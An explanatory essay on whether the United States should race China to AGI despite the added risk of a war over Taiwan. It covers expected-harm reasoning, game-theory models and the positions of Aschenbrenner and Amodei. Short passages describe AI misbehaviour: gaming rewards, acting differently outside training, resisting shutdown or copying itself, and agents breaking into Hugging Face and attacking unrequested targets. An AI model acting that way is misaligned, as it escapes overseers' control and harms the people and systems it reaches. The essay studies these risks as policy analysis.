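# Whether racing China to AGI is worth the added risk of a war over Taiwan

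## The choice between racing and restraint, and why Taiwan enters it

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and Americans who work on AI policy disagree about whether their country should try to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. One side favours racing, which means speeding up national AI development to reach AGI before a rival. The other favours restraint, which means slowing or limiting that development, alone or by agreement with the rival. Advocates of racing argue that Chinese AGI leadership, meaning that China gets AGI first or holds a lasting lead in it, would be intolerable. Advocates of restraint warn of a war between the two countries, most plausibly over Taiwan and possibly nuclear, and of the risk that humans lose control of AI.

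Racing has backers in Washington. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The paper argues against racing and is also a useful guide to the vocabulary of the dispute.

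### AGI, superintelligence, misalignment and loss of control

AGI is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. There is no agreed test for whether it has arrived. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues report that expected timelines have shortened quickly since then, with many people now expecting AGI within a decade and a few thinking it is already here.

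Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It matters to the race because AGI could do AI research, so each generation of systems would help build a better one. If that feedback is strong, a lead of a few months at AGI could soon become a very large one. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, which would slow the process.

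Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Developers train current systems partly by rewarding behaviour they like, and a system can learn to collect the reward without doing what they wanted. It can also behave well in training but differently when people use it in other settings. Rendall and colleagues cite, among other evidence of rule-breaking in pursuit of reward, reports on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

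Loss of control means humans can no longer stop or correct powerful misaligned AI. When a present-day system misbehaves, its operators can usually shut it down. A superintelligence might first copy itself to other machines or talk its operators out of shutting it down. Rendall and colleagues argue that it would have a reason to resist shutdown whatever its goals, because it could not achieve them once switched off. They do not treat loss of control as certain, and its likelihood remains one of the largest disagreements in the debate.

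### Taiwan and its chips

The dispute over Taiwan long predates AI. During the Chinese Civil War, fought on and off from 1927 to 1949, the Communists took the mainland and the Nationalists retreated to the island. China's leaders have vowed ever since to take control of it by diplomatic or military means, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). Taiwan is now a self-governing democracy, and its government holds that the Taiwanese people must decide their own future. Beijing has not ruled out force, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence* notes.

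Washington has no formal diplomatic relations with Taipei, but it is the island's most important security partner and a major supplier of its weapons. It has not committed itself either to fighting for Taiwan or to staying out, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. The policy is meant to deter Beijing from attacking, and Taipei from formally declaring independence and so possibly provoking an attack, by leaving both unsure how the United States would respond. In 2025, Trump said that only he knew whether the United States would defend the island, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's report *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026). Because the United States might stay out, the probability of a Chinese attack on Taiwan is not the same as the probability of a US–China war.

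Taiwan matters in the AI debate because training and running the most capable AI systems takes very large numbers of advanced processors, and a large share of the world's supply comes from the island. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips there to other firms' designs. Nvidia's newest platform for AI data centres, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' article *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026). That number is not a market share, but it gives some idea of how much besides TSMC an American company would have to replace. Nvidia's competitor AMD depends on Taiwanese firms for its Helios system, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first in-house AI chip. Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. The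 Council's article expresses doubt that new American plants will make a meaningful difference in time, given shortages of labour and water.

China would not necessarily invade for the chips. The same Council on Foreign Relations article argues that AI has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, whose wish for unification predates large language models and does not depend on economic gain. Chinese regulators are even weighing a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC's, which would be an odd step if the government planned to seize those foundries. This seems a good argument that China would not go to war to capture them. It is a weaker argument that China would not use war or a blockade to deny the chips to the United States, because cutting off the supply would hurt China less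 once its own firms had stopped relying on it.

If Beijing's motive for war is mostly unrelated to AI, much of the danger will exist whether or not the United States races. Rendall and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war merely because a nuclear-armed rival was developing AI, which would look harmless from outside. But they think a state might risk war if it saw its rival close to a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate it despite its nuclear weapons. More modestly, they expect a race to worsen existing tensions and so make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

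### Three outcomes, and what racing adds to each

Most of the argument concerns three bad outcomes: a US–China war over Taiwan, Chinese AGI leadership, and loss of control. Racing is meant to make Chinese AGI leadership less likely, but its critics say it makes war and loss of control more likely. All three can happen whether the United States chooses racing or restraint. For example, it might race and lose, taking on the extra risks without preventing Chinese AGI leadership.

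Expected harm offers a way to put such outcomes on one scale. It is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its severity. Suppose that a war would kill one million people, a round number that serves only to keep the multiplication easy, and that war has a 10% chance under restraint and a 12% chance under racing. These percentages are inventions too, and no forecast lies behind them. Then:

- expected deaths under restraint: 0.10 × 1,000,000 = 100,000
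- expected deaths under racing: 0.12 × 1,000,000 = 120,000
- difference: 20,000

Racing adds 20,000 expected deaths. The other 100,000 are expected under either policy, so they give Washington no reason to prefer one to the other. The probability of war is 12 percent under racing and 10 percent under restraint, so racing adds two percentage points. A critic who attributes all twelve points to racing overstates the added risk sixfold.

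The same subtraction applies to the case for racing. However bad Chinese AGI leadership would be, racing should be credited only with the amount by which it lowers the probability of that outcome, and its advocates need to estimate that amount. Even a two-point increase could outweigh the benefit, depending on how severe each outcome is and how far racing moves the other two probabilities.

The subtraction is this simple only because the example assumes that both percentages cover the same span of years and that a war would be equally bad under both policies. If racing made a war more likely to turn nuclear, the expected harm could rise a good deal even if the chance of war stayed at 10%, and an analyst would have to estimate the harm from limited and nuclear wars separately. The three outcomes can also overlap. A war could break out while one of the combatants was deploying unsafe AGI, so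 adding up the three harms may count some deaths twice.

### Defending Taiwan and restricting chips are separate decisions

Defending Taiwan is a separate policy from racing, though the two often appear in the same arguments. A president could race to AGI without defending Taiwan, or slow AI development and still send the navy. In 2026, for example, Trump was proclaiming the American lead in AI while the White House held up a $14 billion package of missiles, anti-drone weapons and air-defence systems for Taiwan that, as ABC News reports, Congress had approved in January. Trump has described the package as a possible "negotiating chip" with Beijing. Taiwan's defence minister maintained in September that American arms sales had not changed, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026).

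The second is the restriction of chip exports. Export controls slow China, while racing speeds up the United States, and a government can do either without the other. It could pair controls with restraint and use the wider lead to spend longer on safety. On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration issued rules to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American AI computing power through data centres in third countries, IBTimes UK reports. But it also allows some sales to China under licence, including of Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

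A fair comparison of racing and restraint therefore assumes the same Taiwan policy and export controls for both. If an analyst compares racing with export controls to restraint without them, any war that the controls provoke will be wrongly attributed to racing. But the policies influence one another. A government set on winning the race has an extra reason to fight for the island that supplies its chips, and if this makes American intervention more likely, the effect should be counted in the added risk of racing.

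### US–China relations in late 2026

Relations between the American and Chinese governments were warmer in the autumn of 2026 than talk of a race might suggest. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In May Xi warned that the two countries could "come into conflict" if Washington handled Taiwan badly. The White House fact sheet on Trump's May visit did not mention Taiwan, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals*.

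The September summit produced two agreements on AI. The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", though the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for systems beyond human ability. Nothing in the Chinese list limits how fast either country may develop AI. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, which may matter more for the risk of war than either AI agreement.

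The September summit settled nothing on Taiwan. Xi urged Washington to oppose Taiwanese independence, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Xi urges Trump to oppose Taiwan independence, cooperate on AI at summit*. The United States has long said only that it "does not support" independence, which stops short of opposing it and does not endorse Beijing's claim to the island. Korea JoongAng Daily lists Taiwan among the topics that dominated the meeting, but Chew (2026), in *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan*, reports that the leaders did not discuss it in detail.

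Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Washington's aims for the AI talks. He said in November that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of a serious AI incident, and that he expected the two to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, and Trump repeated that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Xinhua's account does not mention a November session of the AI Dialogue.

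Xi's warning on Taiwan appeared in two English versions. In Xinhua's, the United States "should do the right thing", while in the one ABC News quotes, it "must keep doing the right thing". The word "keep" would suggest that Beijing was fairly content with American conduct at the time, perhaps including the stalled arms package, but a translator's choice of words is weak evidence.

The leaders' agreement on AI in Shenzhen is even vaguer. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump said both men saw some minimal safeguards as a good thing, and when a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions. At the same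 summit, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

By the end of November, trade had become the greater source of tension. On 24 November an American jury convicted the Chinese technology company Huawei of stealing trade secrets, and the next day the US government proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and warned that it could double. The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026) reports that China said it might take "necessary measures". The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and the two presidents planned to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Dan Wang, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, did not expect the tariffs to derail relations, because Xi has strong reasons to keep relations stable until the Communist Party congress of October 2027.

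## The case that a Chinese lead would be worse than the added risk of war

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest argument for racing in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*. He argues that losing the race would be worse than the risks of running it. He had a stake in the subject. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* recounts that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay after OpenAI fired him.

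### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner starts with military power. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, each abler than the best humans, and thinks it could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks, but he puts the coalition's lead in military technology at 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and over 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive.

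Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, so the Gulf War cannot show that a nuclear power would fall in the same way. Aschenbrenner therefore suggests that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, that mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that was still launched. "It would simply be no contest," he writes, and a lead of a few months might be enough if AI improves quickly. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress. Other analysts doubt that a lead would bring domination at all.

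Next he argues that China could win. If it could not, racing would have little to prevent. In 2024 he estimated that Huawei's best AI chip was only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money. He expected electricity, more than chips, to limit the largest training projects, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. American companies had better algorithms, but their security was so poor that he thought China could steal the algorithms or a finished AGI. His most urgent demand is therefore for better security, with the labs locked down and the big data centres built in America. This seems right on his premises, because if America speeds up its research without protecting it, it also speeds up China's.

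Aschenbrenner thinks a Chinese victory would be intolerable because it might never end. Past dictators had to worry about coups and uprisings because they needed soldiers and police who could refuse an order. Robots built for obedience would remove that check, and AI could assess every citizen for signs of dissent. The result would be lock-in, a political order that becomes nearly impossible to change. Aschenbrenner says he fears this because he wants to keep the competition and experiment through which societies correct their mistakes, not merely because he prefers American values. He says he does not know which values are right.

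He lists the Chinese Communist Party's record, including the internment of a million Uyghurs and the crushing of a free Hong Kong, but concedes that he does not know what the Party intends and that it might even behave responsibly with superintelligence. His case depends on the stakes being enormous ("If America and her allies fail to win this race, we risk it all"), and does not require much confidence that a Chinese lead would end in tyranny.

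Aschenbrenner also would not rely on a treaty. The arms-control agreements of the 1980s left Washington and Moscow with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead on AGI were decisive, a country could win by cheating in secret. He would rather have the democracies build a lead of about two years and use part of it for safety work. In his plan, once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and offer China a share of the benefits, in exchange for China joining a regime to stop the spread of dangerous AI.

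### The war risk he accepts

Aschenbrenner sees a "real chance that the AGI endgame plays out with the backdrop of world war". He expects one of the most unstable international situations ever seen, in which "at least initially, the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". He argues that the leader's advantage would soon become irreversible, so whoever was behind would have only a short time to destroy the leader's data centres. He also noticed that forecasts for AGI and for China's readiness to invade Taiwan both clustered around 2027, and he compared the island's chips to having most of the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960.

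He accepts this as a price. The deal he would offer Beijing is partly meant to avert a last-ditch attack, but he gives no estimate of how likely a war is or of how much racing adds to the likelihood. It is fairly easy to see why someone with his view of the stakes might not bother. Suppose Chinese AGI leadership would be ten times as bad as a war, and racing raises the chance of war by two percentage points. Both numbers are inventions. Leaving loss of control aside, racing breaks even if it lowers the chance of Chinese AGI leadership by a fifth of a point:

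- harm added: 2 points × 1 = 2
- harm avoided: 0.2 points × 10 = 2

If Chinese AGI leadership were a hundred times as bad as a war, racing would justify the added risk of war by cutting the chance of a Chinese lead by just a fiftieth of a percentage point. Almost any belief that racing works would then be enough to support it. This makes the argument powerful, but it also makes it depend almost entirely on how much worse a Chinese lead would be than a war, which Aschenbrenner describes vividly but does not quantify. The risk of losing control of AGI also has to be counted. If that would be as bad as permanent tyranny or worse, a small increase in its probability could cancel the gain just as easily.

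### Washington's version

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had much the same goal in 2024 when it called for a new Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall and colleagues quote it. It proposed multi-year government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their supplies under the Pentagon's procurement rules. The text of the recommendation includes nothing about how Beijing might react.

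Technology executives were making a similar case. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the campaign and notes that the story benefits the people telling it. Andreessen, an investor, had already used the threat of Chinese dominance to argue against AI safety regulation. Their interest in the outcome does not make them wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence for the claims they haven't supported.

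The Trump administration adopted the goal without settling what would count as reaching it. In September 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, said the country needed a "metric for winning", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became one of the clearest advocates of keeping the lead. In May he called keeping it "of utmost importance" and said the lead was why Beijing was willing to discuss guardrails, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). That is a mild form of Aschenbrenner's idea that China will negotiate once it is behind. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to the South China Morning Post's *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026). Taken literally, this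 makes a Chinese lead a bigger risk than any war the race might cause, though he may not have had that comparison in mind.

Trump held to the same position in September, when the heads of several AI companies backed a slower pace. He replied that the United States must not lose to China and called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*. These statements do not mention war, so the administration appears to be leaving that risk out of its argument.

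The administration's conduct also fits poorly with the strongest form of the argument, that Chinese AGI leadership would be close to the end of freedom. Shortly before January 2026, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 processors in return for 25% of the revenue. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach counts such looser export controls among the departures from the security response that Aschenbrenner had predicted, and finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Either the administration does not think the stakes are that high, or it thinks the sales do little to help China catch up.

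### Amodei's change of pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares Aschenbrenner's fear of an authoritarian victory but has come to a different view about speed. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay, is mostly about what AI could do for health and prosperity, but it also proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI. The coalition would do this by scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries, and would then use the benefits of AI to attract other countries. At that stage he treated moving fast and staying ahead as parts of one plan.

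*The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, emphasizes danger. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), Amodei writes that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and that it is unclear whether humanity can cope. One of the dangers is what he later called "ultra-repressive, AI-powered tyranny". Six days before the essay appeared, he told an audience in Davos that the H200 sales were a "major mistake" because the United States was many years ahead of China in making chips (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

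He gave his fullest account of the military stakes in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He imagines AI as a country of 100 million geniuses in a data centre, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone production, weapons research, and so on. A nation three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He proposes that democracies share chips within a coalition, deny them to adversaries, and defend one another with AI. He hopes the whole world will eventually join the coalition.

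Amodei does not mention Taiwan in that essay. This is surprising because a coalition trying to control the supply of AI chips would depend heavily on factories in Taiwan, and Taiwan, as a democracy, would be an obvious member. But if coalition members must defend each other, admitting Taiwan could end American strategic ambiguity, while excluding it would leave the supply chain exposed.

In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. In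 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had then. Now he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three parts: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, agreement among companies in democracies on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He specifies that training would continue. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part.

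Amodei still argues that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), and that projects linked to the Party could end up able to "militarily dominate democracies". On this view, democracies may slow down only by as much as they are ahead. By the definitions used here, he now favours limited restraint for the sake of safety while keeping the racers' aim. He changed his position because of new evidence about loss of control, and his reasons for slowing do not suggest that he thinks Chinese AGI leadership is less likely or less harmful than before.

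Under the limit Amodei sets, American companies that are nine months ahead of China can delay by at most nine months, and by then they will have lost their lead. They can slow down and stay ahead only if China slows too or something else holds it back. Amodei would keep export controls to hold China back, and he points to the Cold War arms talks as a precedent for both sides slowing down, as Falcucci notes in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*.

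But China may reject a pact that preserves the American lead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that it will not sign one that leaves it permanently in second place. In an early sign of resistance, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Some supporters of racing disliked the proposal for the opposite reason. Leavy (2026), siding with Trump, called it a gift to China.

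The September passage on China describes war as something a Chinese lead would make possible. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but complains that Amodei does not explain how Beijing would react to the overwhelming American advantage he wants. Chinese leaders might think they were running out of time to act. Aschenbrenner at least addressed that question, though his answer was that the danger had to be accepted.

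### Why restraint might also lead to war

Supporters of racing can argue that restraint also risks war, because a China that pulled ahead might attack Taiwan or force it to submit. Prasad and Welch made this argument in *AI Race*, after the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They compare AI to the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, which had no finishing line and in which either side could recover lost ground. They argue that falling behind is dangerous at any point in such a race. If Xi thought that China had caught up with the United States but would soon fall behind again, he might feel that he had to move on Taiwan before he lost the chance, whereas a secure American lead would deter him.

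If they are right, an estimate that stops when AGI arrives could get even the direction of the effect wrong. Take some invented chances of a war beginning in each period:

| | Before AGI | After AGI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Restraint | 4% | 4% | 8% |

Racing adds one percentage point to the chance of war if we count only the years before AGI, but it lowers the chance by two points over the periods before and after AGI combined. Since racing can lower the overall risk of war, a critic cannot assume that it raises it.

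The history Prasad and Welch cite supports their case less than they suggest. They quote the historian Nick Mulder on the pressure leaders feel when they expect their position to get worse. His examples are Nationalist China in 1937, where some leaders preferred to fight Japan before it grew even stronger, and Japan in 1941, which attacked the United States because it expected to become more dependent on it. America had by far the stronger economy in 1941, but this did not deter Japan and was part of what made waiting look worse. Racing could put the same pressure on Chinese leaders if they saw the United States pulling away. The most dangerous situation seems to be one in which Chinese leaders expect to be weaker later but still think they have a chance now, and either policy could produce it.

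This argument is also in tension with Aschenbrenner's. Prasad and Welch think the loser of an AI race can catch up again. Aschenbrenner thinks the winner's advantage may be permanent, which is why he would go to such lengths to avoid losing. An advocate who uses both arguments has to say whether the loser can catch up. If it can, a period of Chinese leadership is bad but survivable, and the severity multiple shrinks. If it cannot, the main worry is no longer a temporary window over Taiwan.

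If AGI gave China a permanent advantage, China might not need to fight for Taiwan. Taiwan could give in to a threat that nobody could resist, and few people might die. Losing its self-government would still be a serious harm, but it would be a harm of Chinese AGI leadership, and including it among the harms of war as well would count it twice.

Holding China back can also affect the risk of war. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul favours some limits on Chinese access to sensitive technology but warns against separating the American and Chinese economies, because a China that no longer depended on American trade would have less to lose by invading Taiwan. A coalition like the one Amodei proposes would therefore have to deny China chips without ending the trade that gives it a reason to keep the peace.

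## The case that racing creates more danger than it removes

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to race because he thinks superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the same premise but argue that it makes racing too dangerous.

### The dangers of pursuing a decisive advantage

The critique has two premises. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman think this would take a way to overcome nuclear deterrence and a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. The other is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and put their own survival first. The argument for racing depends on both premises too. If China did not understand what superintelligence could do, it would not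 be racing to build it, and the United States could take its time.

The first danger is that racing could lead to war. Nuclear powers are reluctant to attack each other because the victim could still retaliate. If American superintelligence were about to remove China's ability to retaliate, Chinese leaders would have good reason to attack before it was ready. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping that Washington would also want to keep the war limited. Many of those factories are in Taiwan, so on this argument the island could become a target even if Beijing had no use for its chips. The argument rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, though Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which states that fell behind regularly turned to force.

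On this argument, the United States could race without a serious risk of war in only three cases. Beijing might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing either. Washington might hide its progress, but its data centres, power consumption and supply chains would be hard to conceal. Or Beijing might think it had a good chance of winning and prefer to wait, but that would require a very close race, in which neither side could devote much effort to safety.

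Aschenbrenner wants democracies to build up a lead and then give up part of it to make AI safe. A lead long enough to allow this may also be long enough to alarm Beijing. His demand for better security has a similar drawback. As long as Chinese spies can steal American models, Beijing can keep up without a war, and tighter security would take that option away.

The second danger is loss of control. An AI system able to defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's too, so losing control of it would endanger its owner as much as anyone. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage and loss of control are likely to occur together. For one system to surpass every army and every rival AI, capabilities would have to improve extremely fast, and methods of control that worked on one generation might fail on the next before anyone could replace them. They do not say how probable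 loss of control is.

The third danger is to democracy in the United States. The company, project leader or agency in charge of American superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China, which would make a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner's argument about obedient robots applies to the United States too. Katzke and Futerman still prefer American dominance to Chinese, provided that the United States remains a liberal democracy. But the benefit of racing should then be counted only as how much lower the risk of lasting tyranny is under an American winner than under a Chinese one. Rendall and colleagues say Aschenbrenner's plan needs a US government that cares about a safety regime, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

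### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

Even if a race is dangerous, the two countries may be unable to avoid it. Both might prefer restraint and still race because neither can afford to hold back. Katzke and Futerman think this is the wrong picture. In their view the superpowers face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. They illustrate it with these payoffs, which are the same for both countries (higher is better):

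| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

(Their own table makes sense only if the second player's payoff comes first in each pair. In the usual order, restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did, which is not the game they describe.)

If its rival holds back, a country gets 10 by also holding back and only 2 by racing. If its rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore the two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but each has difficulty trusting the other to choose it too.

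The payoffs also determine how much trust a country needs. Let q be the probability that the rival will restrain itself:

- expected payoff from restraint: 10q
- expected payoff from racing: 2q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + q

Restraint is better if 10q is more than 1 + q, so q must exceed 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman use this kind of reasoning to conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. But the threshold is so low because the table makes losing the race only slightly worse than a mutual race. Elsewhere they say that for a state concerned with survival, being at an adversary's mercy is a worst-case scenario. If the payoff for losing is changed from 0 to −100, the game is still a trust dilemma, but a country should restrain itself only if 10q − 100(1 − q) is more than 1 + q. It would then have to be about 93% sure that its rival would also show restraint,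 and few arms inspectors could provide that much assurance.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Changing one payoff turns the trust dilemma into this game. If a country that raced alone got 12 instead of 2, it would want to race even against a rival it trusted completely.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, analyzes what this payoff depends on. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates,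 the extra danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline pace. A country that accelerates raises its own chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and pays c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is smaller, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the same two equilibria as the trust dilemma. With the invented values A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 80 = 20, so the game changes when c passes 20:

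| Country's pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 70 | 50 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

Mutual restraint is worth 60, while accelerating alone is worth 70 when c is 10 but only 50 when c is 30. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Katzke and Futerman believe the danger is large enough to make racing alone worse than mutual restraint, while Abraham and colleagues do not estimate how large it is.

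*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, states the same condition in terms of the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, racing while the other side holds back stops being attractive once that probability passes 10%. If losing control would be only as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 50%. The post also correctly points out that making defeat worse never turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. But a worse defeat can make the necessary trust very hard to achieve, as the 93% figure shows.

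The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who thinks the race is unavoidable. He objects that a country can build nuclear weapons and keep them unused as a deterrent, whereas building AGI and using it are the same act, so a country that kept the agreement could not retaliate against one that had secretly broken it. This is a good argument for strict inspections, but it does not show that either side would want to break the agreement, which depends on how dangerous it expects its own AGI to be.

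*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. New weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation can emerge when Root adds the cumulative dangers of misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI. Here too, the chance of restraint depends on how much danger the two governments see.

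### Whether to race if China does

In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country should always accelerate if it expects its rival to. This follows from their assumption, which they list among the model's limitations, that a second racer adds no danger beyond what the first creates. Suppose instead that a second racer adds a further loss d. Accelerating in response would then be worthwhile only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) were more than d. In the example above, if d were more than 20, it would be better to keep to the baseline pace and let the rival go ahead. For an American government convinced that China is already racing, d is the relevant part of the danger, because it is what American acceleration would add.

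In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that no government faces a rival that is certain to race no matter what. Racing gives the rival a reason to race too, and a country that holds back can still try to discourage its rival through deterrence or an agreement with inspections and penalties. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on whether a country should race if its rival were certain to, partly because human extinction may be much worse than the rival's victory.

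They also argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and many of the best models were open for others to download. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper, found in 2026 that China still does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. This is some reason to think mutual restraint is possible. But even without a national race, Chinese companies could follow closely behind American ones and overtake them if the American companies slowed down.

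Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race makes five kinds of catastrophe more likely, each of which could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm. The five are takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI that obeys its owner, preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from humans to AI. Technical alignment research alone would remove only the first, so a country that won the race with an obedient AI might still face the other four.

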